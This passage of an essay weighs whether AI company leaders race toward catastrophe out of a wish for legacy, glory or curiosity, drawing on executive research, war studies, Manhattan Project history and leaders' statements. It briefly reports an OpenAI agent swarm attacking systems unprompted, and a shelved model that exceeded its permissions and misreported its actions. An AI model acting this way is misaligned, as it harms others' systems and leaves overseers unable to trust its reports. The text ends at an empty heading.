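Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That could have been me*, asked whether companies also become more generous after a director dies. They compared 89 companies where a director had died with 89 where none had, matched on size, profitability, board size and the ages of the directors and chief executive. They used a rating of each company's good works in six areas, including the environment, human rights and the treatment of employees. In the years after the death, the ratings of companies that had lost a director rose relative to the others by 57% of the average rating (95% confidence interval about 22% to 92%). The effect was stronger when the death was sudden, although only 12 of the 89 deaths were.

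Chen and colleagues argue that thoughts of death make people want to leave an impact legacy, which means doing something for others that will outlast them. But their rating counted only good deeds, so a company could improve its score by giving to charity while polluting as much as ever. They also found signs that the generosity went mainly to groups the executives identified with. A death might lead the head of an AI company to treat his staff better without making him more careful with the lives of strangers.

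Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, studied more personal reminders of mortality than a director's death. The 60 American chief executives in their sample had fallen seriously ill or had a close relative fall ill or die. Compared with similar companies, theirs cut research and development by 0.75% of total assets, from an average of 6.5%, and capital spending by 1.84%, from 3.1%. They also paid more to shareholders, and their profits and share prices improved.

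So these executives did not respond by starting grand projects to be remembered for. The sample leaves out 16 who lost or gave up their jobs within about a year, so it may miss those who most wanted a quiet life. An AI leader who reacted the same way would spend less on building new systems, but might also cut safety research.

### Vanity and praise

Executives who crave attention run their companies more boldly. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They measured narcissism without questioning the executives, by combining the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, his prominence in press releases, his use of words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and his pay compared with that of the next-best-paid executive. The more narcissistic executives changed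 strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average did about as well as the rest.

This study gives the clearest support for glory-seeking among the studies of executives. But it shows only a correlation, which may arise because boards that already want a bold strategy hire narcissists to carry it out. Narcissists also want admiration from living people, which they would lose if humanity went extinct.

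In a later study, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) examined how narcissism and media praise related to the premiums that 131 chief executives paid in major acquisitions. The premium is the amount paid above the target's earlier market value. With no recent media praise, executives high in narcissism paid a premium of 29%, and those low in narcissism paid 28%. After one highly favourable article, the figures were 43% and 35%. For a company worth $1 billion, the article was therefore associated with an extra $140 million from the more narcissistic executive and an extra $70 million from the less narcissistic one.

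In the driving experiments, praise cancelled the effect of a reminder of death, but the acquisition premiums suggest that praise can encourage risk-taking by itself. Chatterjee and Hambrick think it raises an executive's confidence, although they could not measure confidence directly. If they are right, praise could lead an AI leader to underestimate the risk of disaster and act recklessly, no matter how much he dreaded disaster.

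Chatterjee and Hambrick found too few cases of public scorn to study, but they suggest that narcissists might respond to it by taking bigger risks to prove their critics wrong. If so, fear of infamy would do little to restrain narcissists, the people who most need restraint.

Researchers disagree about how narcissists respond to success. In one of Chatterjee and Hambrick's two samples, good financial results had less effect on narcissistic executives' spending than on that of other executives. According to Singapore Management University, a newer study by Daniel Mack, Gokhan Ertug and others found that highly narcissistic chief executives made more acquisitions after unusually good results, while the least narcissistic avoided them.

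### Executives near retirement

Retirement resembles death in that a person's record is about to become final. Matta and Beamish (2008), in *The Accentuated CEO Career Horizon Problem*, argue that approaching retirement makes executives cautious because they have little time left to repair a failure. Among 293 American companies between 1995 and 1999, those whose chief executives were near retirement were less likely to buy companies abroad, a risky way to expand. The most cautious of these executives had a lot of money in their company's shares and options, so they may have been protecting their wealth as much as their reputations. Serfling (2014), in *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, likewise found that companies with older chief executives spent less on research and had steadier share prices.

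Some executives may instead want to add to their legacy before they retire. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, looked for evidence of this in the patents of 105 American oil and gas companies from 2003 to 2017. They treated patents on renewable energy as risky and potentially historic, and patents on reducing pollution from fossil fuels as safe. As a chief executive approached retirement, the company shifted first towards the safe patents and then, when retirement was close, towards the risky ones.

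Joo and colleagues infer that a wish to build a legacy becomes the main motive as executives approach retirement, but they did not measure anybody's motives. They tried to rule out other explanations with statistics such as consumer prices in the executive's birth year. These mostly track when a person was born, so a difference between generations could still look like an effect of approaching retirement. The size of the shift is also hard to judge, because they describe it as a multiple although the underlying score runs from −1 to 1.

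Family businesses may be another exception to the usual caution. According to IESE Insight, Vanessa Strike and others thought legacy and reputation mattered more in family businesses than in other companies. Joo and colleagues report that Strike's team found family-business executives near retirement still willing to buy companies abroad, a risk that the executives in Matta and Beamish's study avoided. Perhaps executives who expect their children to inherit the company still care about its future after they retire.

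A wish for a legacy may therefore lead executives either to protect what they have or to take risks for something greater. In the oil and gas study, society might well have wanted them to take the risk, since a failed solar patent does not endanger lives. The study also fits AI leaders poorly because its chief executives were about 58 on average, whereas Altman and Amodei are in their early forties.

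### Age and war

Heads of government can start wars, so the risks they take are closer to those in AI. One might expect older leaders to be more reckless, because they have fewer years of life to lose and less time to secure a place in history. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) seemed to confirm this. It examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes. The pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where power rests with one ruler rather than with a party or other institutions.

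But a country that feels threatened may prefer an experienced leader, who will usually be older. Age and conflict would then be correlated although neither caused the other. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck partly determines the winner when a few votes decide an election, so countries where the older candidate barely won should otherwise resemble countries where the older candidate barely lost. The countries that elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict.

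The close elections are better evidence about the effect of age, and they don't suggest that leaders become reckless as they near the end of their lives. But this evidence comes from democracies, and a founder who firmly controls his company may have more in common with a personalist ruler. The earlier study links age with relatively less conflict for such rulers too.

Bertoli and colleagues cite the Athenian debate of 415 BC, in which the young Alcibiades urged an attack on Syracuse and the older Nicias opposed it. Thucydides thought that Alcibiades hoped to gain wealth and fame from the campaign. Alcibiades was counting on victory and not on any consolation if Athens lost. The campaign ended in the destruction of the Athenian force.

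### Gambling for resurrection

A leader can also gamble with his country because he is about to lose power anyway. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection" when the owners of a failing bank do it, since they keep the winnings if a risky bet succeeds and others cover the losses if it fails. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in 1994.

Suppose a war is going badly. If the leader makes peace now, the country loses 10 and he loses his job. If he fights on, there is a 20% chance of a victory with no further losses, in which he keeps his job, and an 80% chance of a defeat in which the country loses 50 and he loses his job. The country loses 40 on average if he fights on, so it ought to make peace. But suppose the leader feels only a tenth of the country's losses, and losing his job is as bad for him as a personal loss of 30. He then loses 31 if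 he makes peace (1 + 30) and an average of 28 if he fights on (0.8 × [5 + 30]), so he fights on.

A wartime leader may risk a terrible defeat rather than accept a tolerable peace because the defeat would be hardly worse for him. An AI leader who discounts catastrophe is in a similar position, because he sees less difference between catastrophe and losing the race.

The comparison fails in several ways. If the leader in the example could make peace and keep his job, he would lose only 1 by making peace, and he would accept it at once. The danger of gambling for resurrection therefore comes from leaders who are losing, whereas a leader who took pride in his own disasters might be careless even when he was ahead. The gambler also hopes to escape disaster and gets no comfort from having caused it.

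Most importantly, he expects to survive defeat. If defeat would also kill him, and he counted his own death as a loss of 200, his average loss from fighting on would be 188 and he would make peace. An AI leader could not escape extinction by going into comfortable exile, so he should normally behave like a leader who would die if defeated.

He might not hold back if he thought that doing so would kill him too. If peace also meant death for the leader in the example, he would lose 231 by accepting it and would again choose to fight on. Hein Goemans argues similarly in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's leaders fought on in the First World War because they expected even a modest defeat to ruin them. An AI leader who is sure that a rival will build an equally dangerous system has the same reason to gamble, whatever he feels about his legacy.

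One remedy is to make losing less painful. If a pension and a promise of immunity reduced the harm of losing his job from 30 to 10, the leader would lose less by making peace (11) than by fighting on (12). Sharing the prize between AI companies works on the same principle.

### The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to consider whether their work might end the world. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists in Berkeley to study the design of a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. If this fusion heated the surrounding air or water enough to keep itself going, it might spread around the earth.

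Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran much of the project's research. In his memoir, which Polborn quotes, Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, soon concluded that the fire could not spread. Fusion would heat the air, but very hot air radiates energy away, and the reaction can sustain itself only if the heating outpaces the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature far beyond the reach of any bomb then under consideration.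 They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

This calculation compares energy gains with energy losses and does not yield a probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, instead describes a demand for a firm conclusion that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later insisted that ignition had never been possible.

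Polborn calls such an exact limit "pure fantasy". In any one model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty is whether the physicists chose the right model. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contained a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance that the air would ignite if so. The overall risk would be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculated risk were zero.

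Bomb designers did make serious mistakes. Polborn describes a hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would be almost inert. He suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk of ignition than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, the lower estimate implies about 7,000 expected deaths and the higher one 23 million, without counting future generations.

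Whatever its origin, Compton's threshold of three in a million implies an intense aversion to catastrophe. If the bomb would have reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, someone who refused to accept a risk of extinction above that threshold was treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. Musk's highest estimate of the risk from AI, 20%, is about 67,000 times the threshold.

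Compton's first reaction also differs from the reasoning that Harris attributes to AI leaders. If an American bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, a German one could have too, so American restraint alone might have saved nobody. Compton still thought the right answer was to stop. However, he wrote this after the war, when he knew the atmosphere had not caught fire and he had reason to present himself as having acted responsibly.

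Hitler apparently disliked the risk as well. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was unhappy that the earth might become "a glowing star" under his rule. Polborn cites this as one reason why Germany did not pursue a bomb, though Speer also wrote that his physicists expected one to take years. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, railways and bridges. Speer is not a reliable witness to his own past, but if his story is true, Hitler, who was obsessed with monuments, worried much less about catastrophe once he had lost the war than when he expected to win it.

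### Why the scientists carried on

In a speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, Oppenheimer said the scientists' motives included the fear that Germany would get the bomb first, the hope of shortening the war, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He said the fear had worn off a little once it became clear that the Allies would win in any case. The underlying reason, he said, was that the work was an "organic necessity", because a scientist can't stop such a thing.

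Germany's defeat tested the first motive, since anyone working only to forestall a German bomb could now stop. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, stopped even earlier. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained that he had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Allied project on grounds of conscience. Leo Szilard, the physicist with whom Amodei identifies, had helped to start the American effort out of fear of Germany, and in July 1945 he organised a petition to restrain the use of the bomb against Japan.

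Nearly everyone else stayed, so fear of Germany can't explain the final months of work. Robert Wilson, who led one of the research divisions at Los Alamos, said long afterwards that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered. It had not occurred to him. People may continue a project for different reasons than they started it. It would therefore be unwise to assume that an AI leader who says he is racing only because his rivals are careless will slow down when they become careful.

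Some who stayed felt a duty to end the war with Japan and save American lives. Others thought their duty was to do the science and let the government decide how to use the result. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were in the second group. People who feel a duty to their country can still greatly fear a catastrophe, but that sense of duty can also relieve them of the need to think about it.

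Rotblat wrote that the colleagues who had scruples most often gave "pure and simple scientific curiosity" as their reason for staying. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and put off the debate about its use until after the test. Oppenheimer gave a similar explanation in 1954, at the hearing after which he lost his security clearance. Asked about the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed in 1949, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards, as they had with the atomic bomb. He was defending himself against suspicions of disloyalty, so he had an interest in making his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb sound purely technical.

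People can feel this kind of curiosity without wanting an audience or credit, but it could still make them careless, because they can satisfy it only if somebody finishes the machine and switches it on.

The best evidence of a wish for glory comes from a letter Oppenheimer wrote for the same hearing. He said almost all the scientists he had recruited knew that the job, if they achieved it, would be "a part of history". He listed this alongside patriotism and the chance to affect the outcome of the war. Because the project was secret, nobody could expect immediate fame, but they could still hope to be remembered later. Rotblat also mentioned colleagues with a more ordinary concern for reputation, who kept quiet for fear of harming their careers.

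So at least some of the bomb's builders had a legacy motive. But they hoped to go down in history for building a weapon that worked and helped win the war, and igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to write that history. Compton, Oppenheimer and Rotblat all described why people worked on the bomb, and none of them suggested that igniting the atmosphere would have been any less terrible because the builders themselves had caused it. However, few people would admit to feeling that way, since vanity is a less respectable motive than curiosity.

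## What AI leaders have said and done

Oppenheimer and Rotblat described their motives after the war, when they knew how it had ended. The heads of AI companies are explaining theirs while still competing to develop the technology, usually to investors, politicians or the public, and they have reasons to sound confident and responsible. A recording shows what a leader said, but not whether they meant it. Emails that became public through a lawsuit are likely to be franker. Private conversations may be franker still, but accounts of them depend on the memory and honesty of everyone who passed them on.

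### On the record

Elon Musk made the public remark closest to Harris's claim. At the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, he wondered aloud whether machines far more intelligent than people would be good or bad for humanity. He predicted that they would most likely be good (Fortune, 2025). Even if they weren't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025; Scientific American, 2025).

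Harris told the story differently in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said Musk had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that, if everything went wrong, he would prefer to be there when it happened. Harris called this a justification for "racing to our collective suicide". Musk may have said something similar to Rogan, but at the launch he was describing how he had made his peace with a bad outcome, not why he was building AI. He spoke only of watching, which suggests that curiosity makes catastrophe a little less dreadful to him, whoever causes it. In the race models, that counts as general indifference rather than pride.

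Sam Altman's best-known remark on the subject came at a technology conference held by Airbnb in June 2015. He said AI would probably destroy the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". At the time he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. When Harris repeated the line in April 2026, in the conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, it became "we'll in the meantime make some great companies". The new wording makes a dark joke about start-ups sound more like a confession. But even in Harris's version, the consolation is business success before the world ends, rather than the glory of having ended it.

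Altman had written seriously about the danger earlier that year. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes him as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best period ever. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or optimism may have suited the head of a growing business. In either case, a leader who comes to think disaster less likely may take more risks, even if he still thinks it would be just as bad.

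Leaders seldom talk publicly about their own place in history. In 2023 Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer to a New York Times reporter, saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. In *Our principles* (2026), he wrote that people at OpenAI "feel lucky to get to take on such important work". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, predicted in February 2025 that people would look back on the start of a golden age of innovation. Both men seem to want, or at least enjoy, a part in something historic. But they describe a future in which people benefit from AI and are still there to look back on it, so a catastrophe would deprive both men of that legacy.

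Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded less pleased with his position. Pillay quotes him as saying that the people leading the technology have "probably too much" responsibility, and he has called for international institutions to monitor AI. Someone seeking sole credit would have little reason to want such institutions, although calling for ones that don't exist is easy.

### Emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit

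Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The lawsuit revealed emails the founders had written only for each other.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which the technology would belong to the world but the researchers would be paid like employees of a successful start-up. Altman therefore held the belief that Harris attributes to AI leaders, that somebody would build the technology regardless, and he also wanted to beat Google. So did Musk, who wrote in 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if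 DeepMind won.

By September 2017 the founders also distrusted each other. They were arguing about who would control a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to. He asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", and complained that Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. In a private journal from the same period, Brockman asked what would take him to a billion dollars.

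These documents are evidence of motives involving money, power and especially enmity. They contain no sign that any of the writers would have found a catastrophe easier to bear if he had caused it himself. Each side chose documents that would help its case, so they aren't a fair sample, and the founders were unlikely to discuss their feelings about extinction while negotiating over shares and job titles. But even two people who worked closely with Altman could not tell what motivated him, so outsiders who have only his interviews probably can't either.

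### Second-hand reports

Harris told his host, Steven Bartlett, that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, whom he did not name, had considered a gamble with a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. The co-founder reportedly said he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Bartlett replied that a friend, a successful businessman, had told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company in the world. Bartlett was shocked by how casually the founder had apparently said it.

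The two stories may come from a single conversation. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that a particular founder would accept the gamble, and that one such report doubles the odds. Two independent reports would raise the probability to 50%, but two versions of the same report would raise it only to 33%.

Harris has also had many opportunities to hear something shocking. On *Making Sense* he recalled that he and a colleague had interviewed the top 100 people in AI in January 2023. If only 2% of such people would talk like the co-founder, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 would. The story could therefore be true but be weak evidence about AI leaders in general, though even one reckless co-founder might matter a great deal if he controlled a leading company.

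If the co-founder did say it, he was willing to gamble with the lives of billions of people who had not agreed, which is Harris's main objection. But the story doesn't mention credit, and the gamble would be the same whichever company's AI produced the utopia or the disaster. A selfish wish for a longer life could explain his answer, since on the simplest calculation, taking a 20% risk would raise even a young man's life expectancy. Harris added that some of the people developing AI hope it will reverse ageing and let them live forever.

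Harris also read out a summary by a friend who had interviewed many people at the top of the AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were doing it, many fell back on determinism, the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and the belief that this replacement would be a good thing anyway. He thought that, at bottom, they had an emotional desire to meet a being more intelligent than any they had met, and an intuition that they would "somehow be a part of it". He said they felt that they would "die either way", so they preferred to light the fire and see what happened.

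The friend's account describes at least something like symbolic immortality, since people who feel part of the new intelligence might feel that they would survive in it. But he compressed many conversations into a few sentences, so he may have been describing a common outlook or combining views that no single person held. Some of the ideas, such as the successor view that Sutton and Page have expressed, also give no one a reason to prefer their own AI to a rival's.

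The phrase about dying either way could mean at least two things. Some builders may mean that they will die of old age unless AI prevents it, in which case they would welcome a cure from anyone. Others may mean that a rival's AI will kill them if their own does not, which would put them in the position of Tan's developers, who race no matter how much they fear catastrophe. Only the preference for lighting the fire oneself resembles what Harris alleges, and the friend described that as thrilling, which sounds more like excitement than a wish to leave something behind.

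Other private accounts differ from Harris's but are no more or less reliable. Bartlett described a billionaire friend who thought even a 5% chance of disaster was reason enough to stop. The friend said that some of the people running AI companies believed the chance was much higher, but felt they had to get there first because they were in a race. An employee of one leading company told a journalist about discussing extinction in very private settings with nearly everyone who mattered, and said the concern was usually genuine.

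Leaders also seem to worry about disasters that people would survive. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, relays a report by Maria Curi of Axios that top executives at several AI companies were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it regards none of them as inevitable. People who make such plans expect the public to blame them, and presumably want to avoid that.

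### Portraits by a biographer

A biographer who talks to someone's colleagues can compare what that person says with how they have behaved over many years. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, portrays three leaders in his 2026 book *The AGI Chronicles*. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the book in a few lines about each man. It also draws on Roose's interviews and podcast appearances, and some of the sharpest phrases may be VandeHei's own.

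In this account, Amodei is a survivalist whose worries about AI go back to the atomic bomb. He used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. His hero is Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged other physicists to keep it secret before he helped start the American bomb project. VandeHei suggests that Amodei believes he is building the bomb and "must get there before the reckless do". VandeHei isn't sure whether the reckless are China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts.

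A person who chooses Szilard as a model may well think about his place in history. But Szilard is famous partly for trying to prevent a disaster, so a man who wanted to be remembered like him would hardly be consoled by causing one. The comparison could still make Amodei race, because it casts him as a responsible scientist with a dangerous rival. Someone who sees himself that way may be slow to notice when his own project has become the main danger.

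Amodei rejects part of this portrait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he denies that his "race to the top" is a dash to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He uses the phrase to mean that a careful company can attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy its practices. He tells recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. But he also insists in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he hasn't entirely given up the idea of a race against the reckless.

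Altman comes across as a brilliant salesman who wants the biggest and fastest of everything. Former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, and VandeHei concludes that his purpose is "the mystery". These accounts are consistent with Sutskever's 2017 email. They would also fit if Altman wanted fame, money, power or simply growth, so they don't help decide between these motives.

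Hassabis is the only one VandeHei describes in terms of glory. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he doubted the approach that gave OpenAI and Anthropic their early lead, and is now "scrambling to recapture his magic and glory". VandeHei also says Hassabis never wanted the race and had hoped to develop AI in a laboratory under the guidance of scientists and world leaders. Human extinction would erase the fame he already has as a Nobel laureate.

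### Warnings, delays and a shelved model

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave up little by signing. Some critics thought they were advertising the power of their products, but most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if talking about it were good advertising. Vishal Maini, a former Google DeepMind employee quoted by Herbst, recalled that when he joined, nobody at any level could mention human extinction in the company's external communications.

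The signatures are therefore reasonable evidence that the three men take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence about the catastrophe payoff, because a leader who found some consolation in extinction could still believe it was likely and that the world should prevent it.

Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Amodei gave two reasons for proposing a slowdown in September 2026. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thought an extra year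 or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of development, and their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. But he also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone who wanted to be first could support that, since companies would keep their positions relative to each other.

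Anthropic has been less willing to stop alone. In a comment on Amodei's essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes relays the company's argument that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion that is missing. The argument is sensible if rivals would carry on at full speed, but a leader who couldn't bear to lose might also make it.

In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay that affected Anthropic's competitive position, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Amodei called this substantial in a race where the leading American companies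 are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The delay is better evidence than a signature because Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying. It counts somewhat against Harris's claim, since a leader who took comfort in a disaster he had caused would be less inclined to spend time preventing one. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to protect its weights from thieves, and six weeks may be far too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes the essay as a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wanted research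 to pause as soon as possible. He and Amodei disagree largely about how hard the technical problem is, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how Amodei would feel about a catastrophe.

OpenAI also confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex the following month, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of how it reported its own actions.

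Shelving the newer model is some evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, since a company that cared nothing for it would probably have released the model. But OpenAI also had business reasons to hold it back. Customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, and OpenAI already had a strong substitute to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The decision shows that OpenAI would give up a product to avoid an ordinary kind of failure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would give up the race to avoid extinction.

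On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean it, they reject both the successor view and the idea that having built humanity's replacement would be a consolation.

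There are reasons to doubt such statements. Alex Bores, a New York politician quoted by Axios, argued that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. Both men had observed Anthropic's leaders firsthand. Coxon accused them of gambling with people's lives, but this does not imply that they would find comfort in losing the gamble.

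### Would a leader let a safer rival finish first?

A leader who mainly wants humanity to survive should be willing to lose to a company that is more likely to build AI safely. OpenAI once promised to do this. In its April 2018 charter (Willison, 2026), OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first (archived in ETO AGORA). OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

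The charter's promise was a remarkable one for a company to make, but it left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough, and how close the rival was to AGI. A company could sincerely intend to keep such a promise and never find a competitor that qualified. Herbst argues that the leaders of the labs are racing because they are afraid of each other, and that each thinks he is "the safe pair of hands". If so, they could all sign the charter without changing what they do.

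The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit and most people thought AGI was decades away. In the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues studied, a player's cooperation while AGI is distant is weak evidence of what it will do near the end. The promise became harder to keep as the technology improved and OpenAI's rivals caught up.

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles. Euronews (2026) noticed that they do not mention stepping aside. In the closest passage, Altman predicts periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies can collaborate in this way and still compete to finish first. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not explain why the commitment to step aside was missing.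 In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work.

Leaving a promise out of a new document is not quite the same as breaking it, and OpenAI may have had innocent reasons. Several companies are only months apart, so there may be no single leader to assist, and helping one rival could concentrate power, which the new principles oppose. Still, OpenAI dropped the commitment at about the time it was becoming relevant. Five months later, its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI.

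OpenAI's board may have come closer to handing over the lead in November 2023, after it dismissed Altman. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, and that it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever had just helped remove Altman and cared a great deal about safety, so his reluctance suggests that even a worried founder may not want to give his company to a rival. He may also have doubted that Anthropic would be any safer.

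Amodei does not make the same promise for Anthropic in either of his essays on pacing. He writes that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a different condition from a rival being safer. He also thinks that his race to the top works better for a company in the lead, because a leader has more power to get the others to follow. That belief gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead even if nobody there cares about credit, though it is also convenient for someone who does.

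A refusal to step aside would still not prove what Harris alleges. Suppose a leader thinks his own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and accepts that a rival's has a 90% chance. If he competes, he is sure to win. Count a safe AI as worth 1 to him, whoever builds it, and a disaster as worth 0. With no other motives he should step aside, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Now let success be worth an extra *k* if it is his own. He will compete if

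0.8(1 + *k*) > 0.9,

so a bonus of just over 12.5% is enough. Money, power or credit for a good AI could easily provide that much. If he has no such bonus but gives a disaster of his own making a utility of *a*, he will compete only if

0.8 + 0.2*a* > 0.9.

This requires *a* to be above 0.5, meaning he would have to find destroying the world himself more than half as good as saving it. So when leaders refuse to let a safer rival win, it is more likely because they want the rewards of success.

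The promise would be a better test if someone other than OpenAI were the judge. Evaluators working inside several companies could compare the companies' precautions, and the companies could agree beforehand to help whichever one the evaluators judged safest. The companies could also guarantee an equal share of the profits to any that stepped aside, to remove the financial reason for refusing. A leader who still refused would probably want credit or power, or distrust the evaluators. Even a leader who accepted might want credit, since stepping aside to protect humanity could bring more fame than finishing second.

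### What each motive predicts

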